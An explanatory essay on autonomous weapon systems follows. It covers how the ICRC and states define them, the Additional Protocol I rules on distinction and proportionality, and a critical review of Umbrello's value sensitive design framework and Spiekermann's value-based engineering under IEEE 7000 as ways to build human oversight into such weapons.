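# Value-based design and human oversight frameworks for autonomous weapons

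## Autonomous weapons, the laws of armed conflict and design for values

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against targets such as incoming missiles. For more than a decade, governments, engineers and philosophers have argued over which of them, if any, are acceptable. Supporters of design-based approaches hold that engineers and armed forces can make such a weapon acceptable by building moral values, legal rules or human oversight into the machine and the way people use it. They disagree about what to build in and how to tell whether it has worked.

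### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is essentially that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, shape, movement, sound or a radar signal, and it strikes when the reading fits a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know beforehand which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

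A weapon can meet this test without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit) and close-in weapon systems (radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship). A drone that only flies itself does not meet the test, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already picked. Decision support systems, which only recommend targets to a human, do not meet it either. The difference is whether the system itself selects the target, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls selection the core of the definition.

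States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, though several use one close to the ICRC's. The wording in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is nearly the same, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that this definition depends on the human operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. However, the directive does not apply to mines (text in Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), whereas the ICRC treats them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. France has reserved the term for machines that can change their own rules of operation, which would probably exclude nearly every weapon now in service.

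The closest thing to a common text is the characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems that a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In the United Nations transcript of the meeting, the group's chair called this a "working characterization" and explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between attacks in which the planners have chosen a particular enemy formation and attacks in which they have named only a class of targets and the system determines which members of that class to strike. The characterization applies in the second case.

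The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari writes that the phrase "functionally integrated" in earlier drafts excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery. The new wording, which covers components that merely operate together, could include any sensor or computer in a military network that might contribute to an attack. The chair thought the old and new wordings meant the same. Turkey put on record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The wording is a non-binding basis for further negotiation.

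### Approving, stopping or only launching an attack

An important difference between weapon systems is the role they leave to a person. In some systems, a person must approve each attack, which is usually called having a human in the loop. Under the ICRC's test, these are not autonomous weapons, because the person still selects the target. In systems with a human *on* the loop, a person watches and can stop an attack, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. Close-in weapon systems work this way because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. In systems with a human out of the loop, a person only launches or places the weapon and has no part in what follows, as with a mine or a loitering munition that has no link to its operator.

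According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armed forces use most of these weapons where there are no civilians. Mines are a long-standing and harmful exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with more types of target, more mobile weapons and more offensive uses.

These labels describe how a weapon is used, and not always the weapon itself. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original US directive in 2012, notes that the Aegis system on US Navy ships and the Patriot air defence system both have modes with different levels of autonomy. A crew can move from approving shots to supervising them without changing any hardware. The power to stop a weapon is also of little use if the operator has neither the time nor the information to exercise it. This is one reason diplomats and philosophers ask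 for "meaningful human control", which is control strong enough to keep a weapon's use lawful and people answerable for it.

### The legal rules and the people they bind

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. They apply to autonomous weapons, as the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons reaffirmed in 2019, although they were not written with such weapons in mind.

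| Rule | Additional Protocol I | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Nobody may launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. |
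| Precautions | Article 57 | Attackers must take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. |
| Unnecessary suffering | Article 35(2) | Parties may not use weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. |
| Persons *hors de combat* | Article 41 | Nobody may attack a person who is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. |
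| Martens clause | Article 1(2) | Where no treaty rule covers a case, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people. |
| Weapons review | Article 36 | A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. |

Some states, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol, but customary law still binds them to the rules on distinction, proportionality and the protection of people *hors de combat*. The duty to review weapons is less firmly established, and Turkey told the Geneva group that it would carry out such reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

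The rules are short and leave much to judgement. Under the rule of distinction, for example, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time" (Article 52(2)). A warship nearly always qualifies, but a hotel qualifies only while it has a military use, such as housing troops, and a requisitioned truck becomes civilian again when soldiers stop using it. If there is doubt about a person, or about an object normally used for civilian purposes, the Protocol presumes civilian status.

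It is harder still for a weapon to identify which people it may lawfully attack. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for private gain keeps the protection of the law, but one who does so to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. The two thefts would look the same on camera. There is also no single agreed sign of surrender. The United States and Canada read a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium read it as surrender. Before an engineer could make a weapon "recognise surrender", somebody would have to decide which signs count.

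Proportionality also requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage before the strike, though the two have no common unit. Both depend on where and when the strike falls, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know.

The legal distinction between indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks matters especially to anyone who hopes to solve these problems by design. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in itself, if in the normal or expected circumstances of its use it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An attack can be indiscriminate under Article 51(4) even when the weapon is lawful. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates a system tuned to enemy troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger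 it. Better sensors may keep a weapon from being indiscriminate by nature, but good engineering only partly settles whether the commander should have activated it at that place and time.

All these duties fall on states, other parties to a conflict and people. Article 57(2) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the US directive likewise places the duty to follow the law of war on the persons who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that, according to the chair of the Geneva group, some governments want new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

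An autonomous weapon changes when people must make legal judgments about an attack. The ICRC argues that the attack begins at activation because nobody intervenes afterward, though it concedes that views differ on when an attack begins. On its view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, whoever or whatever triggers the strike. No commander could do this for a weapon that roams freely for a week. It is feasible only with tight constraints on targets, place and time, some of which designers can build into the weapon.

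### From a value to a design requirement

Writers on design commonly use "value" loosely to mean something that people consider important in life, such as safety, privacy or dignity. A norm is an instruction, based on a value, about what ought or ought not to happen. A design requirement is a property that a system must have and that engineers can build and check. A values hierarchy is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

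A rifle's safety catch illustrates a value, a norm and a design requirement. The value is safety. One norm that serves it is that the rifle must not fire unless the shooter means it to. One design requirement that supports this norm is that pulling the trigger must not release the firing mechanism when the lever is set to "safe", which an armourer can check in a minute.

A safety catch is not the only requirement that would satisfy the norm. On an M16 rifle, the catch is a position on the lever that also selects the mode of fire. Glock pistols have the safety in the trigger, so the striker cannot move until the shooter presses the trigger fully. Both designs serve the same value and norm, but they affect people differently. A separate lever briefly delays the shooter, which may be fatal to them under fire but may help the person they are aiming at. A safety in the trigger removes the delay,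 but some shooters with small hands have trouble pressing it. Turning a norm into a requirement therefore involves a choice that favours some people over others. Meeting the requirement also does not guarantee the whole value, since a soldier can still shoot a prisoner with a rifle whose safety catch works perfectly.

Value sensitive design is a method for making such choices deliberately and early. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it for computer systems in the early 1990s, on the premise that technology is never value-neutral. It combines three kinds of investigation, and designers are meant to go back and forth between them.

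The conceptual investigation is about which values are at stake, whose they are and how to trade them off against each other. For the rifle, one question is whether "safety" means the shooter's, a bystander's or the target's. The empirical investigation uses interviews, focus groups and observation to study the people concerned. It might cover how soldiers handle the safety catch with cold hands or in a panic, and whether they would give up speed or protection against accidents first. In the technical investigation, designers examine how a given mechanism supports or obstructs the values, and work out new mechanisms that would serve them better. Most published work on value sensitive design comes from academic researchers who report conceptual or empirical studies. Accounts of the technical step are scarce, even though the method is meant to change what engineers build.

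The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it. For an autonomous weapon, direct stakeholders include operators, commanders and maintenance crews. Indirect stakeholders include civilians in the area and enemy soldiers trying to surrender. Friedman and colleagues introduced the indirect category because designers tend to forget these people. For weapons, this group includes nearly everyone who might be killed, and a design team working in secret will find it hard to interview them.

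The philosopher Steven Umbrello has done the most to apply value sensitive design to autonomous weapons. In *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, Umbrello (2021) proposes a modified version in which designers derive more specific requirements from a set of norms, as a practical way to secure human control over these weapons.

Value sensitive design is a research approach with many variants and no fixed procedure. It differs from value-based engineering, the method of Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues, which the engineers' association IEEE has largely standardised as IEEE 7000. That standard prescribes a process that an organisation can follow and document.

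### Four places to put the safeguard

Umbrello's proposal and value-based engineering both make the design process the safeguard. Designers identify the relevant values, translate them into requirements and build the system to meet them. Some roboticists have pursued the more direct idea of writing the laws of armed conflict into the weapon's software, so that the weapon does not fire when a rule forbids it. Others would give designers, commanders and operators defined duties to direct the weapon, check it and answer for it. Still others want states to limit the weapons themselves by law. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans all autonomous weapons that target human beings, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target and the duration, area and situations of use.

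These positions overlap. Umbrello wants value sensitive design as a means to human control, and the ICRC's list of limits includes effective human supervision. States disagree most sharply over whether any new law is necessary. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia maintained that existing law applies in full and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, while Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November the conference put off choosing between a binding and a non-binding text.

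People who want legal limits on autonomous weapons can still see value in design. The ICRC, for example, asks for weapons that people can understand, supervise and switch off. But it finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because no general target profile is likely to capture all the signs that a person is protected.

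## Umbrello's method: from the laws of armed conflict to design requirements

The ICRC reads the laws of armed conflict as limits on what commanders may do with a weapon. Steven Umbrello has tried to derive engineering requirements from the same laws, in papers, a thesis and a book published between 2019 and 2022. His position changes considerably over those years, and some of the later work fixes problems in the earlier work.

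### A missile interface as precedent

The engineer Mary Cummings applied value sensitive design to a weapon before Umbrello did. In 2006 she published a case study on the control interface for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that commanders would be able to redirect in flight. She put the value of human welfare first and considered it through the principles of distinction and proportionality.

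The Navy expected a single strike to involve as many as 128 missiles. It also wanted missiles that could circle until a target appeared, and somebody would have to decide which one to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain mapped that decision step by step and asked how much of each step a computer should do, on a scale from 1 (the computer offers no help) to 10 (it acts alone and ignores the human). A computer is well suited to finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because that is a search by fixed rules. It is less suited to picking the best of those missiles, because an operator may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as an intelligence report that a second target will soon appear.

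To find out how much help to give with that choice, Cummings and Guerlain made two paper versions of a decision matrix. One showed only the data, and the other added icons marking the computer's suggestions. Sixty-four students from a systems engineering class worked with the mock-ups after about 90 minutes of training. More automation did not necessarily improve their performance, and the study revealed a potential for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cummings and Guerlain therefore kept the automation of retargeting decisions to a minimum.

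They tested an interface on paper, as a step towards a computer simulation. The Navy's own control system for the missile was developed separately, and Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *User-Centered Design*, present that work as a case of prototypes and usability testing. The Tactical Tomahawk was not an autonomous weapon, since a person still chose the target. But the paper-interface study turned a question about values (how far should someone rely on a computer when sending a missile?) into a test that could have come out either way, and the result changed the design.

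A usability test can miss other harms. Cummings (2006) warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a weapon's interface may become a "moral buffer" that lets its users distance themselves from the killing.

### From machine soldiers to a design process

Umbrello first wrote about autonomous weapons as possible replacements for soldiers. In *The Future of War* (2019; journal issue 2020), Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis argued that sufficiently advanced weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. By "ethical" they meant only that a weapon keeps to the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may use violence. They preferred law to moral theory because states have at least agreed on the laws of war, while philosophers do not agree on a theory. In the survey they cite, about 25 per cent were deontologists,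 who judge acts by duties, 23 per cent consequentialists, who judge them by results, and 18 per cent virtue ethicists, who look to character.

They argue that if engineers can build a machine that tells combatants from civilians, the engineers should program the rules into it, and that if this can be done, only such machines should fight. The paper sets aside whether anyone can build one, though it relies on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that machines could come to outperform soldiers.

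One argument in the paper would undermine the later work if it were sound. Following the writer Joseph Nadeau, Umbrello and colleagues reason that an agent is responsible only for free actions, and that an action is free only if the agent had reasons for it beforehand. They claim people rarely have such reasons, because people tend to make up their reasons afterwards. A machine built on a theorem prover or a neural network always has them, they argue, so only machines can act ethically. But then nobody could hold a commander or designer responsible, and no one could exercise meaningful human control. The premise about neural networks is also doubtful, because the causes of a network's output are not necessarily reasons. In the 2021 thesis, Umbrello no longer treats these weapons as moral agents and describes them as able to embody values.

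Umbrello (2019) moved from argument to method in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a short paper in the journal *Delphi*. The paper proposed using value sensitive design to translate the laws of war and rules of engagement into requirements. Designers would identify the values of stakeholders, "in this case primarily military stakeholders", study current manufacturing and testing practice, and adapt the method to their own trade. Umbrello hoped that this would also encourage society to accept such weapons. The paper gives translating proportionality into technical requirements as an example of the work needed, but does not attempt it.

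Machine learning makes that work more difficult. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, point out that people may not understand how a system has learned what it does, and that a system that keeps learning may lose the values its designers put in. They modified the method to address these problems and illustrated it with a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The thesis applies the modified method to aerial autonomous weapons.

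By then Umbrello had given up part of the earlier case. The philosopher N. Gabriel Wood had objected that if these machines were as fast and precise as their supporters expect, they could disable an enemy without killing. Killing would then be unnecessary, and the law forbids unnecessary suffering. Umbrello accepts that this objection defeats the argument for preferring lethal machines to soldiers. In the thesis, Umbrello defends the narrower claims that autonomy alone does not justify a ban and that people can keep control of certain aerial weapons if designers and the military organisation share that control. In the 2022 book *Designed for Death*, Umbrello similarly argues for a middle path between a total ban and ungoverned weapons.

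### Three changes for systems that learn

Unlike a rifle's safety catch, many systems that learn from data change their behavior over time, and engineers cannot see how they work. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore make three changes to value sensitive design.

They begin by giving designers a ready-made set of norms for the middle of the values hierarchy. These are seven principles of "AI for social good" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. Three concern the manipulation of a system's inputs, privacy and fairness. The weapons example in the thesis uses the other four:

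- Norm 1, falsifiability and incremental deployment. Designers state requirements that a test could show the system to have failed, and test them in steps from the laboratory to the outside world.
- Norm 3, receiver-contextualised intervention. The system acts in ways that suit its users, who can ignore or modify what it does.
- Norm 4, receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes. The system's explanations suit the people who receive them, and those people can know what it is for.
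- Norm 7, human-friendly semanticisation. The system does not hinder people from giving meaning to things and making sense of them.

The method then separates values to promote from values to respect. For weapons, Umbrello takes the values to promote from the laws of armed conflict. The values to respect come from a European Union expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (being open to explanation). Designers turn the values to promote into criteria that a weapon should meet as far as possible, and the values to respect into constraints that any acceptable design must satisfy. The method separates the two because a system could satisfy every constraint and do no good, and a developer could use a good cause to justify ignoring the constraints.

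This arrangement treats explicability as a fixed constraint and distinction as a matter of degree, which reverses the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to target civilians, rather than requiring them only to avoid it as far as possible, and explicability is not a rule of armed conflict. A defender could answer that the prohibition binds the commander, whereas an engineer can only lower an error rate, and that some legal duties, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, do come in degrees. This is a fair point about sensors, but somebody must still decide what error rate is low enough to use the weapon, and that figure would be a constraint.

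A diagram in Umbrello's thesis presents Article 36, on weapons reviews, as a value to respect, but the text introduces it as one to promote. It is hard to read as either kind of value, because it is a procedure that a state must carry out.

The last change is to continue the method for as long as the system is in use. Designers monitor the weapon and redesign it if its behaviour drifts or involves a value that nobody had considered. Umbrello holds that states should prohibit systems that cannot be monitored and redesigned in this way. Meeting this condition is difficult for a secret weapon in the middle of a war.

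### Choosing the context and the values

The modified method has four steps: analyzing the context, identifying values, formulating design requirements, and prototyping. Designers repeat these steps as they learn more.

In context analysis, designers examine why people want a technology and where it will be used. For autonomous weapons, Umbrello lists the aims of removing people from danger and saving money without losing effectiveness. These aims can conflict with each other and with the law, and the context affects which of them designers put first.

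In the second step, designers gather the values. From the laws of armed conflict, Umbrello uses distinction, proportionality, military necessity and limitation, the rule that the means of warfare are not unlimited. He excludes good faith and humane treatment because they govern how armed forces behave, not how a tool works. One diagram lists the protection of people *hors de combat* under humane treatment, so that protection is excluded too, although a weapon that picks its own targets would need some way to respect it.

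Starting from law does address a common complaint about value sensitive design, that it has no way to distinguish moral values from stakeholders' preferences. If the law supplies the first set of values, officers and contractors cannot vote to drop the protection of civilians.

Umbrello reinterprets some of the general AI values to fit weapons. "Prevention of harm" cannot mean doing no harm, so Umbrello interprets it as competence, meaning that designers and users must understand what the weapon can and cannot do. Fairness comes to include support for distinction, among other things. Umbrello then adds values specific to the context, including the economic interests of manufacturers. Umbrello also counts manufacturers as direct stakeholders, which keeps them from leaving all moral responsibility to the officers who deploy the weapon.

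### From distinction to a manual override

For the third step, Umbrello draws two values hierarchies for an aerial autonomous weapon. Both have distinction as the value to promote. One pairs it with nonmaleficence (the prevention of harm) and explicability, the other with respect for human autonomy. Put together, they look like this:

| Value to respect | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
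| Nonmaleficence | 1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Model validation; adversarial testing; real-time monitoring for drift |
| Explicability | 4. Explanation and transparent purposes | Recourse interface; explanations of predictions with LIME and SHAP |
| Explicability | 7. Human-friendly semanticisation | Dictionary of variables and datasets |
| Respect for human autonomy | 3. Receiver-contextualised intervention | Manual override or "kill switch", local and remote; recourse interface and monitoring panels |
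| Respect for human autonomy | 7. Human-friendly semanticisation | Interpretable models; dictionary of variables and datasets |

Umbrello sets no numerical threshold for meeting any of these requirements. He offers them as an illustration and expects better techniques to replace them, so the omission is not a serious fault in itself. The more important questions are whether an engineer could set the thresholds and what meeting them would show about a target.

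Model validation is the requirement that most obviously needs a number. Engineers run the trained model on new images and count its mistakes. Suppose an area contains *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, and a weapon recognises a share *s* of the military vehicles and mistakes a share *f* of the civilian ones for military. If it strikes every vehicle it classifies as military, the share of its strikes that hit civilian vehicles is *fC* / (*sM* + *fC*).

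If a weapon recognises 95 per cent of troop carriers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for them, about one strike in a thousand would hit a truck in a desert with 200 carriers and 20 trucks, but more than half would on a road with 10 carriers and 1,000 trucks. The weapon's validation score is the same in both places, so a passing score means little unless someone specifies where the weapon will operate.

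Validation also measures agreement with labels that people gave the images beforehand. People can reasonably label a pictured vehicle a "troop carrier", but they often can't tell from the image whether it is a "military objective", because a requisitioned truck looks the same after the soldiers have stopped using it.

In adversarial testing, engineers try to fool the model, for instance with paint patterns that make it misread a vehicle. They could set a pass mark against a fixed list of tricks, though an enemy would look for one that is not on the list. The text of the thesis calls this requirement adversarial *training*, in which engineers instead feed such tricks to the model so that it learns to resist them. Designers have to specify which of the two they require.

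Drift monitoring needs an alarm threshold, and setting one is difficult partly for technical reasons. Software can readily detect unfamiliar scenes, such as snow after a summer of training data. But the term in Umbrello's chart is "concept drift", which is a change in what familiar readings mean. If an enemy gives up armoured vehicles and starts to move troops in ordinary pick-ups, the pick-ups look the same as before. Detecting that change requires information about what the vehicles were really being used for, which in combat arrives after the strike, if at all.

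The requirements for explicability are harder to grade. LIME and SHAP are two standard ways to explain a single prediction. LIME makes many slight changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results, which shows which features mattered for that input and others close to it. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between the prediction's score and the average score among the features. For a vehicle, either method might show that a gun barrel raised the score and a row of windows lowered it.

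That could help an engineer catch a model that has learned to recognise mud instead of tanks. It would not show that the vehicle is a lawful target, since the explanation of a wrong answer can look as sensible as the explanation of a right one. A useful pass mark could require that operators who see the explanations catch more of the machine's errors than operators who do not. Cummings and Guerlain's paper mock-ups come closer to such a test than anything in the weapons example.

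The recourse interface is odd for a weapon because recourse in civilian AI usually means a way for people to challenge or change a decision about them, such as a refused loan, and the target of a missile cannot do this. Umbrello seems to have operators in mind, as the interface is meant to help people understand the system's behaviour in real time. For the monitoring panels, Umbrello cites Fair-MAML, which is a method for training models to treat groups fairly when data are scarce, not a monitoring technique.

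Norm 7 loses much of its content on the way down the hierarchy. It requires designers to leave people able to give things their meaning. Deciding whether someone is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, or has just surrendered, means interpreting what that person is doing. Taken seriously, the norm would count against any weapon that settles such questions by itself, which includes most autonomous weapons aimed at people. In the chart, it becomes a dictionary of variables and datasets and a preference for interpretable models. An auditor can check that the dictionary exists and is complete, but even a complete dictionary leaves the machine to decide who is a target.

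The manual override is the easiest requirement to test. Engineers could require the weapon to break off within two seconds of a command, at a given range, with and without jamming, and repeat the test a thousand times. But the override reveals the least about whether a target is lawful, because it helps only after a person has noticed a mistake. The hierarchy also does not settle what the weapon should do when an enemy cuts the link. Carrying on may complete the mission, while breaking off spares people whom nobody can check any longer. Value sensitive design exists to make such choices between values explicit.

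Almost every requirement in the chart could stay if "distinction" at the top were replaced with "sound lending decisions". Floridi and colleagues wrote their norms for AI in general, and the resulting requirements describe a well-tested, well-documented system that a person can switch off. A commander who wants to obey the rule of distinction has good reason to insist on such a system, but no line of the chart mentions civilians or military objectives. A requirement derived from distinction itself would have to name a type of target, the objects a sensor most easily confuses with it, the places of use and the maximum acceptable error rate.

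Umbrello relies heavily on the fourth step, prototyping, and does not claim that a finished hierarchy proves a weapon lawful. William Roper, a former US Air Force acquisition chief, had told the *Washington Post* that it is better to let AI "start doing and learning" than to study it first. Umbrello rejects this and asks for trials that begin with mock-ups and grow step by step, much as drug trials do. War games would test how a weapon responds in complicated situations, and early trials would also show how people behave around it, which is very hard to predict without testing. Umbrello calls such testing necessary but insufficient.

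The comparison with drugs is limited because civilians near a weapon's first real deployment, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Keeping the trials on a test range avoids hurting anyone, but it doesn't expose the weapon to people trying to deceive it while fighting for their lives.

### Leaving distinction to the mission briefing

In the context analysis, Umbrello claims that designers of aerial autonomous weapons may set distinction aside in favour of military necessity and proportionality. Umbrello reasons that distinction is already a necessary part of pre-mission briefings, so it may not need priority as a technical requirement. This claim fits badly with an example built on distinction.

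This is partly right, because air forces do much of their legal work before take-off. Staff gather intelligence, validate targets and choose weapons, and a pilot who bombs a bridge on the target list relies on that work. But people selected that particular bridge beforehand. With an autonomous weapon, staff may specify only a class of targets and an area, and they cannot know in advance whether a vehicle that appears later will be a troop carrier or a civilian truck.

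The claim is most plausible where the briefing leaves the weapon almost nothing to confuse, as on a stretch of open sea containing only warships. Even there, planners need to know how often the weapon mistakes one kind of ship for another before they can call the area safe enough. That error rate is a technical requirement concerning distinction.

It is also hard to see how designers could prioritize proportionality after setting distinction aside, since estimating harm to civilians requires some idea of who the civilians are. A page later, Umbrello writes that proportionality assessments "belong firmly in the operational level", meaning the planning and conduct of missions. By the reasoning applied to distinction, designers would then set proportionality aside as well. Military necessity cannot legally outweigh distinction, since the Protocol makes no exception for militarily useful attacks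 on civilians.

Umbrello writes "may" and presents the case as an example of how context can alter priorities. Umbrello takes a much stricter position in the conclusion of the thesis, arguing that autonomous weapons need detailed awareness of their surroundings, that the technology of the time could not provide it, and that weapons without it risk breaking the law and should be prohibited. These positions conflict, because if a weapon must understand its surroundings to be lawful, then distinction is a technical requirement, and probably the hardest one on the list.

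### Objections from fellow supporters of the method

Some criticism comes from people within value sensitive design who also want to use it on autonomous weapons. It mainly concerns the 2019 and 2020 papers, which predate the thesis.

One complaint is that Umbrello and colleagues reject the view that technology is a neutral tool, yet write as if a weapon had no ethical character until somebody programs the laws of war into it. If technology is not neutral, the weapon's values are already present in the choice of sensors, the battery life and the balance between false alarms and missed targets.

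Umbrello and colleagues partly anticipate this complaint. They explain in a footnote that by "value-laden programming" they mean the deliberate programming of values, and that designers' choices always bring in other, implicit values, which they identify as a subject for later research. The paper's wording elsewhere invites the complaint, but the fault is one of emphasis more than a contradiction, and the thesis partly corrects it by addressing embodied values.

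The complaint about stakeholders is more serious. A method that consults mainly the military is unlikely to win society's acceptance, which was one of the aims of the *Delphi* paper. Umbrello's best reply is that the law already represents everyone else. In the thesis, Umbrello calls the laws of armed conflict the best approximation to what people collectively value in wartime institutions, and asks designers to consult indirect stakeholders as well as direct ones. The only group added in the worked example, though, is the arms industry. Civilians are represented only by treaties that diplomats drafted decades ago, and nobody asks them how they would weigh a missed target against a mistaken strike.

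Critics also think Umbrello and colleagues make turning law into code sound too easy. Targeting involves many people and many earlier decisions, and a programmer who formalises a rule must choose how sensitive each sensor is, how much weight its data carry and how certain the system must be before it fires. Umbrello can reply that the early argument was conditional and that the thesis abandons the idea of a machine soldier programmed to apply the law. Planning staff, operators and manufacturers all have a part in the later account.

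Setting a higher confidence threshold for firing will spare more trucks, but the weapon will also fail to fire on more troop carriers. Somebody still has to decide how many missed carriers are worth one spared truck, and Umbrello does not specify that number in the worked example.

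## Value-based engineering under the IEEE 7000 standard

Value-based engineering is a method in which an organisation writes down such numbers and records who chose them. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, developed it with her doctoral student Till Winkler and others. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, call value sensitive design the method's main predecessor. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, object that value sensitive design never gave companies a process they could follow consistently.

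Spiekermann helped start the IEEE 7000 project, wrote the first drafts and was vice-chair of the working group, so her articles largely assess her own work. According to Technology and Society, an IEEE magazine, the group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots, and the seventh draft was approved in June 2021. IEEE (2021) published the standard that September. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), is numbered 24748-7000 and sets out five processes.

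### Context and values

In the first process, context exploration, the team writes a "concept of operations", a rough account of what the system will do, where, with whose data and for whom. The team also sets the system's boundaries. Spiekermann and Winkler hold the organisation responsible for its partners' contributions too, and recommend choosing partners who give access to their systems. For a weapon that takes target data from third-party sensors, the analysis would therefore include the suppliers of that data.

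The standard works best when the team knows the context of use, and less well for a generic camera or computer chip. This limits its usefulness for military software, some of which starts out as a general product. Spiekermann and Winkler mention Project Maven, in which Google engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that their generic computer vision technology would be used for military purposes. They advise teams to begin the context analysis by the time someone trains the system for a particular field.

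The second process is to elicit and rank values. A specialist called a value lead guides representatives of the direct and indirect stakeholders, who answer three questions, each taken from an ethical theory:

- Utilitarianism: what good and bad consequences would the system have if people used it on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of the people concerned in the long run?
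- Duty ethics: which of the values at stake are so important that the participants would want everyone to protect them?

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it. Spiekermann and Winkler use several theories because designers who only list harms and benefits are already following a kind of utilitarianism, usually without noticing.

The questions were tried on a telemedicine start-up that planned to refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. Its business plan contained 12 values. The stakeholders came up with 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms, though these counts don't measure the quality of the ideas. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, but the virtue question produced the most original ones, including the worry that doctors who rate each other would become competitive and dishonest. This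 worry was well founded. The doctors' associations eventually declined to cooperate, and the company gave up the rankings.

Spiekermann and Winkler also warn against starting from a ready-made list of values, the approach Umbrello takes. In one exercise, students who had read such a list named privacy as the main issue for a system that tracks elderly customers in a fashion shop. Students who had not read the list, but had visited the shop and talked to customers, named helpfulness. The exercise cannot show that the list caused the difference, because the second group had also met the customers, but it does suggest that visits are worth making where possible.

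### Who ranks the values, and whether they can say no

The value lead sorts the answers into clusters. Each has a core value, which people want for its own sake, and several "value qualities" that support or undermine it. The start-up's answers formed 14 clusters. Top managers then rank the clusters by their importance to the system, and the stakeholder representatives are supposed to agree. The criteria include the business mission, whether the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking according to their own maxims.

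Spiekermann and Winkler follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who thought that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and form a natural hierarchy, so they don't regard this as trading one value off against another. Respect, for example, ranks above efficiency because people want efficiency only for the sake of something else. Even if the hierarchy is right, it is of limited help with weapons, because the hardest conflicts often have the same value on both sides. An air-defence crew cannot use it to decide how much risk to their own lives they should accept to spare civilians.

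In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler treated legally recognised principles as the outer boundary of what a company may choose. In the 2022 article, by contrast, a check against the law ensures that a value such as privacy ranks "high enough" for the system to comply. Only the first approach suits the principle of distinction, because distinction is a prohibition.

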